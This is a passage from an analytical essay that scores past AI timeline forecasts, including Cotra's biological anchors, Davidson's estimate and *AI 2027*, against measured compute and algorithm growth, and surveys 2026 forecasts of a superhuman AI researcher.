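That slowdown matters most at the far end. In Cotra's model, developers could afford the evolution anchor only around 2100, not in 2052. The 10.7-fold rate can't last either. If chip prices keep falling as she assumed, the largest training run would cost 1% of American GDP by about 2033 and $10 trillion by 2036. If spending levelled off at 1% of GDP while algorithms kept tripling in efficiency every year, developers would reach the evolution anchor around 2041, or much later if algorithms improved only 1.9-fold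 a year.

### Has anyone passed the lowest anchor?

The measured rates imply that the largest training runs of 2026 use roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of raw computation, after six years of 3.6-fold annual growth from 10²³. That is 200 times Cotra's figure for a human upbringing, but only about a fiftieth of the median for her lifetime anchor.

The anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so effective compute is the fairer comparison. At 10.7-fold growth, it reaches about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2026, 15 times the lifetime anchor's median. Even with only the hundredfold improvement in algorithms that Cotra thought possible, the total is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, still above the median.

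AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so the lower half of the lifetime anchor now looks wrong. But this barely affects Cotra's model, because she gave the whole anchor a weight of 5%. She also allowed researchers a few years to learn how to use the computation, and at the measured rate they have had it only since about 2025.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* goes further and rules out the short-horizon anchor because, it argues, transformative AI would already be here if doing tasks that take people seconds were enough. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long people take to do the tasks that AI can complete. By this measure, models can already do most tasks that take seconds and many that take hours, yet they are not transformative.

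I don't think this follows. Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples a model needs in training, whereas METR measures the length of the tasks it can do after training. A model that learned mostly from short examples and then completed a day's work would be evidence for the short-horizon anchor. That anchor's median requirement, 10³¹ FLOP, is still about 70 times larger than the estimate for 2026.

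### The forecasts for 2036

Karnofsky could sympathise with any probability from 10% to 50% for transformative AI by 2036, and nobody can score those limits until then. But one of his reasons for the upper limit has weakened. He thought that if the crucial tasks had long horizons, affordable computation would fall nearly seven orders of magnitude short. If algorithms keep tripling in efficiency and spending stops at 1% of GDP, developers will reach the long-horizon median of 10³⁸ FLOP in 2036. At the 1.9-fold rate of improvement, they will be about three orders of magnitude short. Karnofsky's other reasons, such as the time needed to assemble the right data, don't depend on an anchor.

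Davidson's 8% for AGI by 2036 is harder to judge, because he deliberately ignored what AI can do. The person he imagined in isolation has now seen six more years of failure. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance that AGI arrives in the ten years that remain is:

10 / (300 + 70 + 9) ≈ 2.6%

That is lower than his original 4.2%, mainly because fewer years are left. If AGI arrives in 2030, it will suggest that the evidence Davidson left out was far more informative than the evidence he used, though it won't make his method incoherent.

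His assumptions about computation have already failed in one respect. In the lower of his two cases, the computation in the largest run would grow by 3.3 orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2036. At 3.6-fold growth a year, it grew that much by 2026, ten years early. When he spread his belief evenly between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, that much growth carried a 15% chance of AGI, but AGI did not arrive. Someone who updated on this would now give each further order of magnitude about a 5.3% chance of producing AGI, up from 4.5%.

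### How Cotra's critics did

Yudkowsky's two objections to Cotra's method have fared differently. One was that some new approach to AI would make calculations based on existing methods irrelevant. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that has not happened. AI has mostly improved in line with measurable growth in effective compute. The biggest surprise came in 2024, when models learned to use extra computation while answering a question and the length of tasks they could complete began to rise faster. The retrospective describes this as too small a change to be what Yudkowsky had in mind.

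He also argued that AI would come sooner than Cotra's model implied, because either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would have decades to find better ones. According to the retrospective, this reasoning was basically right, though so far the first possibility seems to be coming true.

Cotra's main error was in the direction Yudkowsky predicted. He had said that estimates of the computation required would keep falling as people learned more, and they fell faster than she allowed for. This is only one error, and he gave no rate that anyone could check, but it supports his complaint about her median.

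In the same 2021 discussion, Carl Shulman argued that hardware had contributed more than software to past progress in AI. Based on the measured rates, their contributions were closer to equal. On a logarithmic scale, raw computation supplied about 54% of the growth in effective compute and algorithms about 46%.

Two other critics noticed the weakness that turned out to matter, which was Cotra's forecast for algorithms. The blogger nostalgebraist thought her complicated model mostly restated an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. That was the wrong input to worry about, but he also remarked in passing that her algorithm forecast rested on one study and very little work. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, later complained that she was too confident because she had used single values for the rates of progress instead of ranges. A range of 1.3-fold to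 threefold for algorithms alone would have spread the medium-horizon date in the simplified calculation over more than eight years.

Kokotajlo remembers changing Cotra's inputs at the time to values he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030, so the method could have given a date close to today's forecasts. A sceptic can answer that if the same anchors produce 2030 for one person and 2050 for another, they don't tell us much about the date. Kokotajlo says that he didn't pick the inputs to match his intuitions, and that using the model changed those intuitions. Even so, the anchors gave no reason to prefer his inputs to hers, and it took five years of data to find one.

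### Forecasts that people have scored

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did worse than Cotra on the inputs that both forecast. Their forecasts of prices and spending imply that raw computation in the largest training run would grow about 1.3-fold a year, but the measured growth was 3.6-fold. The 1.3-fold figure is an average over decades, so they may have expected faster growth at first, though their forecast of spending by 2024 was also too low.

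A newer forecast erred in the opposite direction. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their coding and then build superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

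The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the score depends on how they combined them. Their main averages, which weight whole categories of prediction, range from 58% to 66%. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To their credit, they explained why they preferred weighting by category, which produces the lower scores.

Effective compute grew by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, while Cotra had assumed 0.56, so actual growth was about 185% of her pace. *AI 2027* was closer, but it forecast one year ahead instead of five and was written with data that Cotra lacked.

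These scores test whether forecasters understood the trends leading up to transformative AI, not their forecasts of when it will arrive. Someone could predict every trend correctly and still be wrong about how far those trends have to go before it arrives.

### Where forecasters put the date now

The AI Futures Project has changed its own dates several times. A model it released in December 2025 put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved the dates earlier for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

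In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

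log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives a date of about May 2028. Two other methods, based on the length of coding tasks and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar answers, which made him somewhat more confident. On 30 September, in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he guessed there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate their research by the end of 2028.

Six weeks later his forecast had moved again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

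The whole group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without it. The group's members also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
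|---|---|
| Extending AI's improvement in choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, if AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold | February 2027 |

These dates agree fairly well, but so did the ones in August. The methods also share much of their evidence, since several depend on what Anthropic and its staff report. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup in progress anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. At the low end, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold, so there would be little speedup for the August model to explain.

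Others doubt that AI caused the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. He suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later. If so, the acceleration was a one-time increase in speed, and forecasters shouldn't expect the speed to keep rising.

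The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had slowed development and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

A second METR analysis concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted a fixed sample of the company's code. The error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. So in the nine months from February to November, it fell about as much as it would have in five years at the old rate. This is well short of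 the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released a model that combined two years of research at once. Two years at the old rate would explain less than half of the fall, but the old rate is itself too low if OpenAI was struggling for much of that period. The company also had spare computing power to use once it had solved the problem.

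Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of what AI can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indices of capability show no matching break. METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how much they gain from producing more text.

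These forecasts use hardly any of the reference cases that earlier forecasters relied on. Cotra once counted the operations of nematodes, but now works from a record of 13 language models. The AI Futures Project's model still follows her basic method of estimating how much effective compute a milestone requires and when developers will have it. But it now bases the requirement on AI's record of task lengths, uplift and revenue. The milestones are still defined by the human researchers and office workers that AI has to match, but the forecasts no longer use humans to estimate the amount of computation required.

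People will soon be able to check the forecasts for 2027. If no AI can automate all white-collar work by the start of 2028, that will favour a 35% forecast over a 65% one by a ratio of about 1.9 to 1. But these forecasts are conditional on governments and companies not deliberately slowing development, so if either does so before then, nobody will be able to score them.
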